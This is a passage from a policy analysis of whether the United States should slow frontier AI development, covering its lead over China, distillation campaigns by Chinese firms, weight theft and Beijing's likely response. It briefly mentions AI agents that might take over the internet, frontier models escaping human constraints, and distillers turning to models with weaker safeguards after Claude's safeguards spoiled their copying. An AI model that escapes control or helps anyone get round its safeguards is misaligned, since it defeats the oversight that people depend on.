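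Anthropic's other measure has a much smaller effect. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment work. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. The delay is short because other research continues during those six weeks, so the model can start training later with better methods. The estimate covers only the postponed training, not Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects, which could slow the company further.

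A cap on research compute would have the largest effect. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies log how they use their chips, let an independent auditor check the records, and limit research on new capabilities to 15% of their compute. In their example, a company that has not slowed down uses 64% of its compute for this research. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year.

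Suppose that China is five months behind and that an American slowdown does not change when it reaches each milestone. Every month of American delay then costs a month of lead:

| Policy | Modelled American delay | Lead left from five months |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of one training run | 2 to 3 days | 4.9 months |
| 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress | About 4 weeks | 4 months |
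| 60- to 90-day wait | 3.5 to 5 months | 0 to 1.5 months |
| 15% cap on capability research | About a year | None; China leads by 7 months |

The rows use slightly different milestones, and they assume that every leading American company follows the policy. If Anthropic alone waited 14 days, its American competitors would continue and the country would lose less of its lead. The assumption about China is probably too pessimistic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, because the American models they could copy would be less capable and there would be fewer new methods to steal.

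Waiting periods and compute caps also differ in when they take effect. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a post by two of the project's researchers, favours combining them. A cap slows research immediately, while a long wait becomes more useful as companies rely more on AI to do their research. The same researchers have also considered much stricter rules than Amodei's. *How to pace the US frontier* suggests allowing companies to use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Alternatively, it suggests reserving 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, which would leave at most 5% for work on new capabilities.

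All these estimates depend on when dangerous AI would otherwise arrive. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) changed one assumption in a model based on the AI Futures Project's, so that AI improves more slowly at judging whether a better test result reflects real progress, which is hard to check automatically. AI that outperforms top experts then arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027, a 20-month difference that is larger than the delay from any policy in the table. The estimates are therefore more useful for comparing policies than for predicting dates.

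### Is the available time enough?

In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wrote that "every month of lead will matter for safety too". Whether the lead is long enough depends on how much time alignment needs.

Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two, and believes developers can make the risks "very small" if they make the right choices. Lifland does not expect researchers to know within a year or two, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Since the American lead is far shorter than that, he concludes the United States probably needs an agreement with China. If China refused, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing.

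Neither of them measures how much each month reduces the risk. Even the year or two that Amodei hopes for would exceed a five-month lead by seven to 19 months, so Chinese progress would have to fall behind schedule by at least that much. Gould and Bostock point out that his waiting period would not produce such a delay. He would need a much longer wait or additional limits to reach his goal.

Some safety work might not use up any of the lead. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute between research on new capabilities, safety research and customers. If the company takes the extra compute for safety from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates. In Gan's main example, moving compute from customers to safety early reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger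 is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

These figures depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, which Amodei and Lifland disagree about. Still, the figures suggest that the United States should not judge its safety effort only by how many months of lead it gives up. Companies would lose revenue, which they also need to buy chips. A 14% chance of catastrophe is still far above the very small risk that Amodei and Lifland want.

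The United States also has to decide when to use its lead. If the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, as Amodei argues, researchers would learn most from a slowdown just before models became dangerous. That is also when Aschenbrenner wanted to use the lead. Lifland would instead pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If the United States waits, theft could erase its lead first. The government would also have to recognise the critical moment and act on it while AI research is accelerating. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that within six to 12 months, a misaligned group of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. If he is right, the United States cannot wait much longer to use its lead.

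## Would China keep advancing without new American models to copy?

If American companies stopped building stronger models, Chinese companies would probably keep advancing, but more slowly. Nobody has measured how much more slowly. A leader has to discover which methods work, and a follower can save some of that effort by copying the leader's results, reading about its methods, or just knowing that something can be done. That advantage would shrink if the leader stopped advancing, which is partly why Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect an American slowdown to slow China too.

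Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how companies with little compute can keep up with richer ones by inventing better methods, reproducing the leader's methods, or training on the output of the leader's models. Only inventing better methods can take them past the leader. Copying therefore mainly affects how soon China would catch up with a paused United States. How fast it pulled ahead afterwards would depend on its own research.

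### How distillation works

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions and tasks, saves the answers, and trains another model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this to make small, cheap versions of their own models. The most useful answers include a reasoning trace, the working a model writes out before its final answer. American companies often hide or summarise these traces to make copying harder. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how developers also use strong models less directly, to clean up training data or to grade another model's attempts at a problem.

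Some abilities transfer much better than others. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small open-weight model on the output of three commercial American models. On school-level word problems, the small model scored 3% after training on questions and final answers alone, and 52% to 55% after training on reasoning traces. On harder competition problems, the traces raised its score only from 11% to between 12% and 16%.

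How much a model gains from copying also depends on its size. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek's R1 with smaller models trained on its output. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84% on a set of mathematics problems, where R1 scored 97%, but only 34% on graduate-level science questions, where R1 scored 72%. A version with 32 billion parameters came within ten points of R1 on both. The leading Chinese models are far larger than that, so size limits them less.

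Reinforcement learning is a more serious limit for Chinese developers. During this stage, a model has to learn mostly from its own attempts. Training on another model's answers, known as distillation, can get it started but cannot replace that learning. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, argues that distillation matters less as developers put more effort into reinforcement learning. He thinks it helps most when a model enters a new field, such as advanced physics, where American models are far ahead.

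### The allegations of 2026

In a February 2026 memo to a House of Representatives committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. OpenAI said it had detected new, disguised ways of evading its defences (Taipei Times, 2026). It also linked some of the accounts involved to DeepSeek employees, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*.

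Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it accused Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, named seven Chinese companies and gave much larger numbers. All the counts below are minimums.

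| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai | Not named | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
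| SenseTime | Not named | No count |

These counts are a poor guide to how much the companies learned. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and gave the customers Claude's answers. They kept some of these exchanges for training, but part of the traffic was only customer service. Alibaba allegedly also used Claude in its research, to help build reinforcement learning tasks and study model designs. Such help speeds up a developer's work without showing up as copied answers.

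The NSA, CISA and FBI supported the allegations in September, when they published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies, adding StepFun to those Anthropic had accused, and called distillation the core of their development strategy. Some of the details are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

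The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to influence K3, which Moonshot announced only weeks later. Anthropic's September account fits his view, since Z.ai is the only company it describes as targeting Fable. The agencies may have evidence they did not publish.

### Chinese replies and American countermeasures

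The companies accused of distillation have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared in February. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Global Times in June, according to Chen and Zhang (2026) in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, which instead quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute. Tian called distillation a common industry technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". In September, China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale (2026) in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

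The American government has mostly issued warnings. The White House published a memorandum about the campaigns on 23 April 2026, a day after a House committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish those responsible. According to Uren, the administration dropped a plan in June to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. The September advisory urged American companies to share intelligence and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected copiers. The government blacklisted an Alibaba subsidiary in November, but for its ties to a company caught up in a crackdown on chip diversion (Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*).

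Technical defences have had some success. Anthropic says Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills and gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. But Z.ai's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. Uren doubts anyone can close the market that supplies access to these models. Students, professors and programmers in China also use it, often paying 70% to 90% less than the official price, and resellers earn extra money by selling records of customers' conversations to AI developers.

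### What would stop in a pause, and what would continue?

During a pause, American companies would release no stronger models, but they would presumably keep selling their existing ones. Chinese developers could keep copying those through distillation until they had little left to learn from them. They would have more trouble copying models that American companies had finished but not released. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use.

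American researchers' published papers would remain available, and universities could keep publishing unless the pause covered them too. New results from the frontier companies would mostly stop. Chinese developers would also keep learning from each other. In *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, the newsletter writer aiproem relays unverified claims from people in the industry that Kimi 2.5 and GLM 5 both build on DeepSeek's open designs. One said months of experiments at their own company could achieve less than waiting for DeepSeek's next release.

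Knowing that a result is possible can help developers even without details, as it did when DeepSeek followed OpenAI into reasoning models. Epoch AI also cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small team of academics nearly reproduced within seven months of its release. During a pause, Chinese developers would still know that a model like Mythos can be built. But nobody would show them what else is possible, and they would have to pay for more of the failed experiments themselves.

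A pause could lead more researchers to move to China and take unpublished knowledge with them. Some who wanted to keep building stronger models might leave a country that had forbidden it. At present, American labs pay more. Epoch AI puts junior researchers' salaries at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. Epoch has no estimate of how much knowledge reaches China through staff moves.

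Spies would also keep trying to steal algorithms and model weights during a pause. Algorithms would be especially useful to a country trying to overtake the leader, because it could use them in its own models.

### Can Chinese developers advance on their own?

Chinese companies have made advances of their own. DeepSeek published multi-head latent attention, a design that reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of a long text. It also published GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that saves compute by scoring each answer against other answers to the same question. Both address a shortage of compute. But Epoch AI points out that Google and OpenAI developed the biggest innovations, including the transformer (the design behind modern language models) and reasoning models. It expects companies with more compute to keep finding more of these innovations, because testing ideas takes so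 much compute.

Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, points to an experiment in DeepSeek's R1 paper. DeepSeek trained one version with reinforcement learning alone, without first giving it examples of reasoning. It learned to reason, though less efficiently and with some odd behaviour. This shows that Chinese developers do not need American reasoning traces to train a reasoning model. American models may still have influenced this version, since the security agencies allege that DeepSeek also used distilled data for V3, the model this version was built on.

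Copied answers can improve a model as large as Kimi K3, but Moonshot still had to design it, gather enormous amounts of text and keep thousands of chips working together. It could do all of that again during an American pause if it had the chips. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

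Some Chinese work has no American model to copy. Training on Huawei's chips requires software that American companies have had no reason to write, so if Meituan did train a model on domestic chips, as it claims, that would be strong evidence of independent engineering. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* notes that ByteDance has video data at least as good as Google's. Hacking ability is a weaker example. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) cites Z.ai's GLM 5.1 against the White House's view that distilled models never match the original, but Z.ai later tried to copy American hacking skills for GLM 5.3.

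It is less clear whether China could quickly replace the training data it now gets from American models. Beren, who works at the American AI company Zyphra, says American developers pay experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. China has plenty of experts who could do the same, and Beren thinks its companies copy models because that is cheaper. CNAS, by contrast, takes the small size of China's expert-data industry as a sign of dependence. Both could be right at different times. Interconnected expects the loss of distillation to be a "temporary setback", worst for independent companies such as Moonshot and milder for large ones with their own data.

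American companies can also copy Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, used data generated by the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 to train its Inkling model. If open-weight Chinese models overtook American ones during a pause, the paused companies could therefore learn from them, which would make it easier to catch up later.

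### How much of China's pace comes from copying?

No study answers this well. CNAS explains that a proper test would train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark results can't separate copied progress from independent progress either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding and science than on abstract puzzles, but that could just as easily be because Chinese developers put more effort into useful skills as because those skills are easier to copy. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from another Washington think tank, reaches the same conclusion about benchmarks.

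Researchers have therefore relied on indirect evidence. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) reviewed Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that distillation was essential to the rise of Chinese models, with reasoning the main ability sought. CNAS argues that Chinese companies would be making a "remarkable strategic error" if their large distillation campaigns brought them nothing. That is true, but access is so cheap that even a modest benefit could justify the effort.

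The amount of data is large enough to matter. In February, Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, also by Lambert, estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. He thought this could meaningfully improve a model's later training, but he did not consider distillation crucial and doubted that anyone could express its effect as a number of months. At the same 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. His February judgement may therefore understate the effect for Alibaba, though ability does not grow in proportion to data.

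Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a company approach the frontier with several times less compute. If that saving worked like extra compute for research, then by Parrack's exponent a twofold saving would make research 1.4 times as fast, and a fourfold saving would make it twice as fast. Without distillation, Chinese companies would then work at about 70% or 50% of their present speed, respectively. This conversion is rough, because using less compute for training does not speed up every part of research.

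A forecast by Anthropic implies a similar or larger effect. In May 2026 it wrote that the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stopped both distillation and China's evasion of chip controls. For a five-month lead to grow that much in two years, Chinese progress would have to slow to about 71% of the American pace for a 12-month lead, or 21% for a 24-month lead. Anthropic campaigns for both measures and does not say how much each would contribute. Because the figures cover both, the effect of stopping distillation alone must be smaller.

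If copying supplies an estimated share s of China's pace and all copying stops, China's speed c in the lead formula falls from 1 to 1 − s. An American lead of L months would then last L ÷ (1 − s) months under a full American stop.

| Share of China's pace from copying | A five-month lead lasts | A seven-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 months | 7 months |
| A quarter | 6.7 months | 9.3 months |
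| Half | 10 months | 14 months |
| Three-quarters | 20 months | 28 months |

If copying accounts for half of China's pace, a pause could last 14 months instead of seven before China caught up. But that assumes all copying stops when the pause begins. If Chinese developers could keep copying until they caught up, they would still catch up in seven months. They would then slow to half speed and need another 14 months to build a seven-month lead.

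The likely result is somewhere in between. Suppose the United States leads by seven months, and two of those months come from unreleased models that China cannot copy. China would cover the first five months of the gap at normal speed and the last two at half speed, catching up after nine months. To get closer to 14 months, the United States would have to restrict access to its existing models as well as stop building new ones, at a high cost to the companies that sell them.

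### Stolen weights and the case for slowing down

The theft of an American model's weights could make all these figures irrelevant. Distillation copies some of a model's abilities over weeks or months, but stolen weights would give China the whole model at once, even if its owner had never released it. The thieves could also read the model's hidden reasoning and train other models on it without being noticed. Parrack warns that theft could close much or all of the American lead "overnight", and this could happen whether or not anyone paused. China would still have less compute to run the model, so the United States could keep more copies running.

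*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report that Parrack cites, lists 38 ways to attack an AI company's weights and describes five levels of security. The highest level would protect against most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Parrack doubts that companies are ready for an attack by a state and thinks they would probably need outside help to prepare. Anthropic's disclosures about distillation concern Claude's answers and describe no theft of its weights, but a spy might steal weights without leaving any trace for a company to report.

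The theft of an American model would do more lasting damage during a pause. The stolen model would otherwise fall behind within months as American companies built better ones, but during a pause it would remain as good as any American model, and Chinese developers could improve on it. A longer pause would also give spies more time to steal the same weights. But continuing at full speed would not protect the lead either, since spies who had stolen one model could steal the next.

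A slowdown would give companies time to improve their security, as Parrack argues, but they would still have to store the weights of existing models in many data centres to serve customers. The case for slowing down is therefore stronger if companies improve security before they give up much of their lead. If the weights were stolen after development had stopped, companies would have no newer model to help them regain the lead.

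## Would China race ahead during an American pause?

Chinese companies would probably keep building stronger models if the United States paused, because no current Chinese policy requires them to stop. There is much less evidence that the Chinese government would respond with a crash programme to build superintelligence. People who use the China argument often treat these two forecasts as one, and so fail to separate three questions: whether Chinese leaders aim to build superintelligence, whether they fear losing control of it, and whether they would restrain their companies during an American pause.

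An American pause could hand China the lead even if Chinese leaders have no interest in superintelligence and never decide to race. If Chinese companies kept their present pace, they would close a five-month gap in five months, or somewhat longer if they had fewer American models to copy. The leaders' aims matter more for what happens next, including whether China would speed up once it was close to the lead and whether anyone there would want to stop.

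### Do Chinese leaders aim at superintelligence?

China's biggest AI policy of recent years, "AI+", is about using AI throughout the economy. Its main targets, according to Lee (2026) in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, are that adoption of AI agents and the newest smart devices should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping also called AI a new engine of economic growth and compared it to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. A commentary by the state broadcaster CCTV, *面对AI时代之问 习近平以三喻作答* (2026), explains that AI+ and market competition give the horse its speed, while laws and ethical rules are the reins.

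For *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) asked a dozen specialists about Chinese views of AI. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, told him that AI is by far the technology Chinese leaders care about most, but that they see it as a way to improve many industries. Americans judge each new result by whether it means AGI is close, while Sheehan thinks Chinese leaders do not start by expecting AGI.

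This preference may partly reflect China's shortage of chips. The Council on Foreign Relations calls the Chinese case against large language models "self-serving" and leaves open whether China is concentrating on the physical economy by choice or by necessity. In an essay that Thompson quotes, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab writes that Chinese researchers tend to expect human-level AI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans are more likely to expect a sudden explosion driven by software. China has many robot makers and few advanced chips, and the opposite is true of the United States. If the chip shortage explains much of the Chinese view, that view could change as Huawei produces more chips.

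Some Chinese scholars also doubt that the American approach will succeed. Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, predicts that America's "AI bubble" will burst and considers China's industry more resilient. A leader who believed this would see little reason to copy the American pursuit of superintelligence, whether or not the Americans paused.

Company founders are more ambitious. According to a leaked transcript that Thompson cites, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors at a private meeting in May 2026 that he was devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who considers himself an outlier in how seriously he takes such statements, says Moonshot has the same goal. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". *Trump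 on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) collects both remarks and concludes that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. But CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (October 2025) noted that Alibaba had publicly embraced both AGI and superintelligence as goals.

American officials and advisers sometimes infer a national race from such ambitions. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told a House committee that the United States was in two races with China, one for commercial dominance and one towards superintelligence. He considered the second unprecedented and harder to understand (Beall, 2025). The founders' statements support his view about companies, but they do not show that the Chinese state has made superintelligence a goal. As far as outsiders can tell, the state spends mostly on AI adoption. But adoption also pays for data centres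 and better models, so a state that wanted only useful AI could still finance much of the work that leads to superintelligence.

### Do they fear losing control of it?

Xi called for AI to remain under human control when he met Trump at the White House on 24 September 2026. Xi urged safeguards, while Trump resisted new limits (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). According to the Chinese government's account, Xi also said the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and work together to prevent its misuse (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

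The remark was consistent with what Xi had said at home. In his July speech, he said AI should be a tool that people can trust, and he asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to keep it safe and controllable, according to Xinhua's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026). None of this is specific to superintelligence, since a government could also want human control over a driverless bus or a system that approves loans.

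A more specific warning appeared on 16 November in Qiushi, the Communist Party's main journal of theory. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing warns that in an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, which could threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But some readers take it as the journal's own view and see no change of policy, and the Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. Eleven days later, the journal's website published a shorter version, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (Qiushi, 2026), which repeated the warning word for word.

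Qing's article recommends red lines that nobody may cross, room for companies to experiment, and international cooperation that begins with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief and public health. It also blames unnamed countries for damaging trust with export controls. A Party official who read it would learn that loss of control is a respectable concern, but the article does not ask anyone to slow down or to restrain a laboratory.

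Chinese scientists have gone further for some years. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and his Tsinghua University colleagues Zhang Yaqin and Xue Lan helped to write *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), a paper in Science that warned of an irreversible loss of human control. In January 2026 the Party's main newspaper, People's Daily, published a conversation about superintelligence between its commentator Peng Fei and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026). China Daily published an English version the next month, *Superintelligence development* (2026), with the subtitle "Better slow than sorry". Zeng argued that people would probably be unable to understand many of a superintelligence's thoughts, which would make it harder to control. China Daily added that the views were not necessarily its own,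 but state editors still gave space to an argument for going slowly.

The Party also has an older and more immediate fear that AI will weaken its hold on the country. Lee, of the Washington think tank SCSP, describes a September essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen listed six categories of AI risk, starting with political security. He worried that hostile forces could use fake videos and automated accounts to divide society, and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could cause unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and more domestic technology, but not slower development. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, likewise considers China's AI race inseparable from the need to preserve Party control.

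Lee therefore describes the Chinese debate as one between control and speed, whereas Americans argue about safety and speed. Lee also asks whose control Xi means when he calls for human control. Fear of losing political control and fear of unsafe AI could still lead to the same action. A government that does not tolerate independent newspapers has good reason to dislike an AI system that nobody can correct, even if it does not accept Western theories of misalignment. But the Party may be overconfident, believing that its methods for controlling information will also work on advanced AI.

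### Chinese rules and what companies do

In some respects, China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does. The Cyberspace Administration, the Party body responsible for the internet, supervises content rules, registers algorithms, assesses their security and requires labels on synthetic media. Its latest governance framework recognises the risks of losing control of AI and of people using it to make biological weapons. The Ministry of Science and Technology helped issue trial rules for ethics reviews, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has written a framework with "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous capabilities. Lee thinks the officials and researchers who work on these extreme risks have far less power than the security and industrial ministries.

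Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the safety commitments that frontier developers made in Seoul in 2024. Other Chinese companies later joined a domestic pledge. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for extreme risks but does not publish the results. According to Lee, Chinese developers usually worry less about catastrophic risks than about breaking rules on politically sensitive content, because a violation could ruin their business long before any catastrophe happened.

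Chorzempa adds that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers. They think American companies are solving the hard problems of alignment and security, and that they can use the solutions later. This reliance could help during an American pause if American researchers spent the time on alignment and published their findings. But if a Chinese company overtook the paused Americans, it could no longer rely on others to find the problems in models at its level, and it would be taking the largest risks of anyone.

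The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. It also published the weights, so anyone with enough skill and computing power can try to teach the model what Moonshot left out. The decision is real evidence that a leading Chinese company will accept a somewhat weaker product for safety's sake. But it concerned misuse by people and barely affected Moonshot's market position, so it is weak evidence that the company would stop building stronger models.

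### How China reacted to Amodei's essay

*What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang and Sheehan, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, examines how Chinese officials and commentators responded to Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026. It draws on official statements, state media editorials, reporting in China's technology and business press, and private conversations with members of China's AI policy community.

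The official response was hostile. When a journalist asked about the essay two days after it came out, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hinder good global governance, and called for open and inclusive development. In Xinhua's account, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), he did not say whether development should be slower. The nationalist Global Times called the essay a "Cold War script" that hid measures to contain China behind concern for safety.

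Later editorials in Global Times and China Daily made the charge in more detail. They interpreted Amodei's combination of export controls and global safety rules as a plan to shut China out of writing those rules, and accused American companies of using China as an excuse for enormous spending and for regulation that would keep out smaller competitors. In Qi's article for Global Times, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicted that no company would slow down, because each wanted the others to slow down while it kept going.

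Zhuang and Sheehan point out that most of this criticism concerned how Amodei wrote about China and barely addressed the merits of slowing down. They think the Party will always respond to an attack on itself before it considers any proposal that comes with it. Earlier events support this view. In June and July, Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies had already said that safety might require slower development. Chinese media covered these statements, but the government did not respond and no large policy debate followed. This evidence is imperfect, because Amodei's essay also attracted far more attention everywhere.

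Outside the official outlets, an argument can still be received well in China when the person making it is hostile to the Party. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes Chinese coverage of an earlier essay in which Amodei warned of an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare" under the Party, but one article called him "gentle and elegant". In April 2026, a widely republished Chinese commentary also prominently featured Senator Bernie Sanders's worries about human extinction.

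The study's main finding is that China's technology and policy community is sceptical of pacing but has not rejected it. Some sceptics distrust Amodei's motives and others doubt that a slowdown could work. Americans reacted in roughly the same way. In private, some influential policy advisers told Zhuang and Sheehan that they were increasingly worried about the risks of frontier AI and interested in pacing as one possible response. But Zhuang and Sheehan say clearly that the wider community is not embracing the idea.

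This is the best evidence available, but readers cannot tell who these advisers are, how many there are or whether any leader listens to them. Advisers willing to discuss AI risk with an American think tank may be more worried than their colleagues. Public statements since the study have been less encouraging. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee for AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and rejected restrictions based on "one concern or another". Faisal (2026) relays the remarks from the South China Morning Post in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. Gao was speaking about American calls for a slowdown, so his remarks don't show what he would advise if the United States had already stopped.

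### The case for expecting China to race

A sceptic can accept this evidence but give it little weight. Xi's promise of human control does not constrain him, because it sets no deadline and limits no model. It also makes China look responsible beside an American president who opposes restraint. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. The leaders agreed on a channel to discuss AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but neither promised to slow down.

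Chinese AI safety policy has long had competitive motives. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, found that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but was still tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress. The army's interests are harder to see. It has written about "intelligentization", the use of AI throughout warfare, for more than a decade, and the government made it a formal objective in a 2019 defence white paper. Lee finds little sign in public doctrine that anyone in the army wants restraint, and any secret plans could be more aggressive.

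On this reading, an American pause would look like an opportunity. Ministries that already want faster development could tell Xi that China had a chance to lead in the century's most important technology, perhaps only for as long as American politics allowed the pause to last. Advisers who urged caution would have to explain why China should turn that chance down. They have less influence than the industrial and security ministries, so they would probably lose the argument unless something had already frightened the leadership.

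Secrecy weakens both the sceptic's case and the reassuring one, because neither side can cite plans it hasn't seen. The Qiushi warning is harder to dismiss than Xi's words to Trump, because the journal's main readers are Party officials. Still, the article was about global governance, and foreign governments read Qiushi too, so the warning may have been meant partly for them.

Some people reject the opportunity argument outright. In CFR's podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, says one of the biggest misunderstandings about the two countries is the belief that China would not slow down if America did. In Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chinese experts make the narrower point that winning a race would not protect the winner from AI's dangers. That gives China a reason to hold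 back only if its leaders think the dangers are large and close.

### How an American pause could change Beijing's choice

The choice can be put in the same terms as the earlier comparison of losses. Suppose that the United States has stopped. Losing control of AI again counts as a loss of 1, and stopping alongside the Americans counts as 0. If China continues, its leaders expect to lose control with probability p. If they succeed, they gain g, the value they place on leading. They do better by continuing when:

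g > p / (1 − p)

Leaders who put the risk of losing control at 5% would continue if they valued the lead at more than about a nineteenth of the harm from losing control. At 30%, the lead would have to be worth 43% as much as that harm, and at 50%, just as much. A change in how dangerous Chinese leaders think AI is could therefore matter more than a change in their ambition. A shared scare, such as an AI system that escaped its owner and did serious damage in China, might also do more to encourage restraint than any American gesture.

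An American pause would give China reasons both to stop and to race. A Chinese stop would reduce the risk by more if the United States had also stopped. Using the earlier illustrative risks of 20% for an American project that races and 30% for a Chinese one, a Chinese stop lowers the chance that at least one project escapes control from 44% to 20% if the United States races, and from 30% to zero if it has stopped. The pause would also remove China's fear of American dominance, which is itself a reason to race. But it would raise g, because China could now take first place instead of just keeping up.

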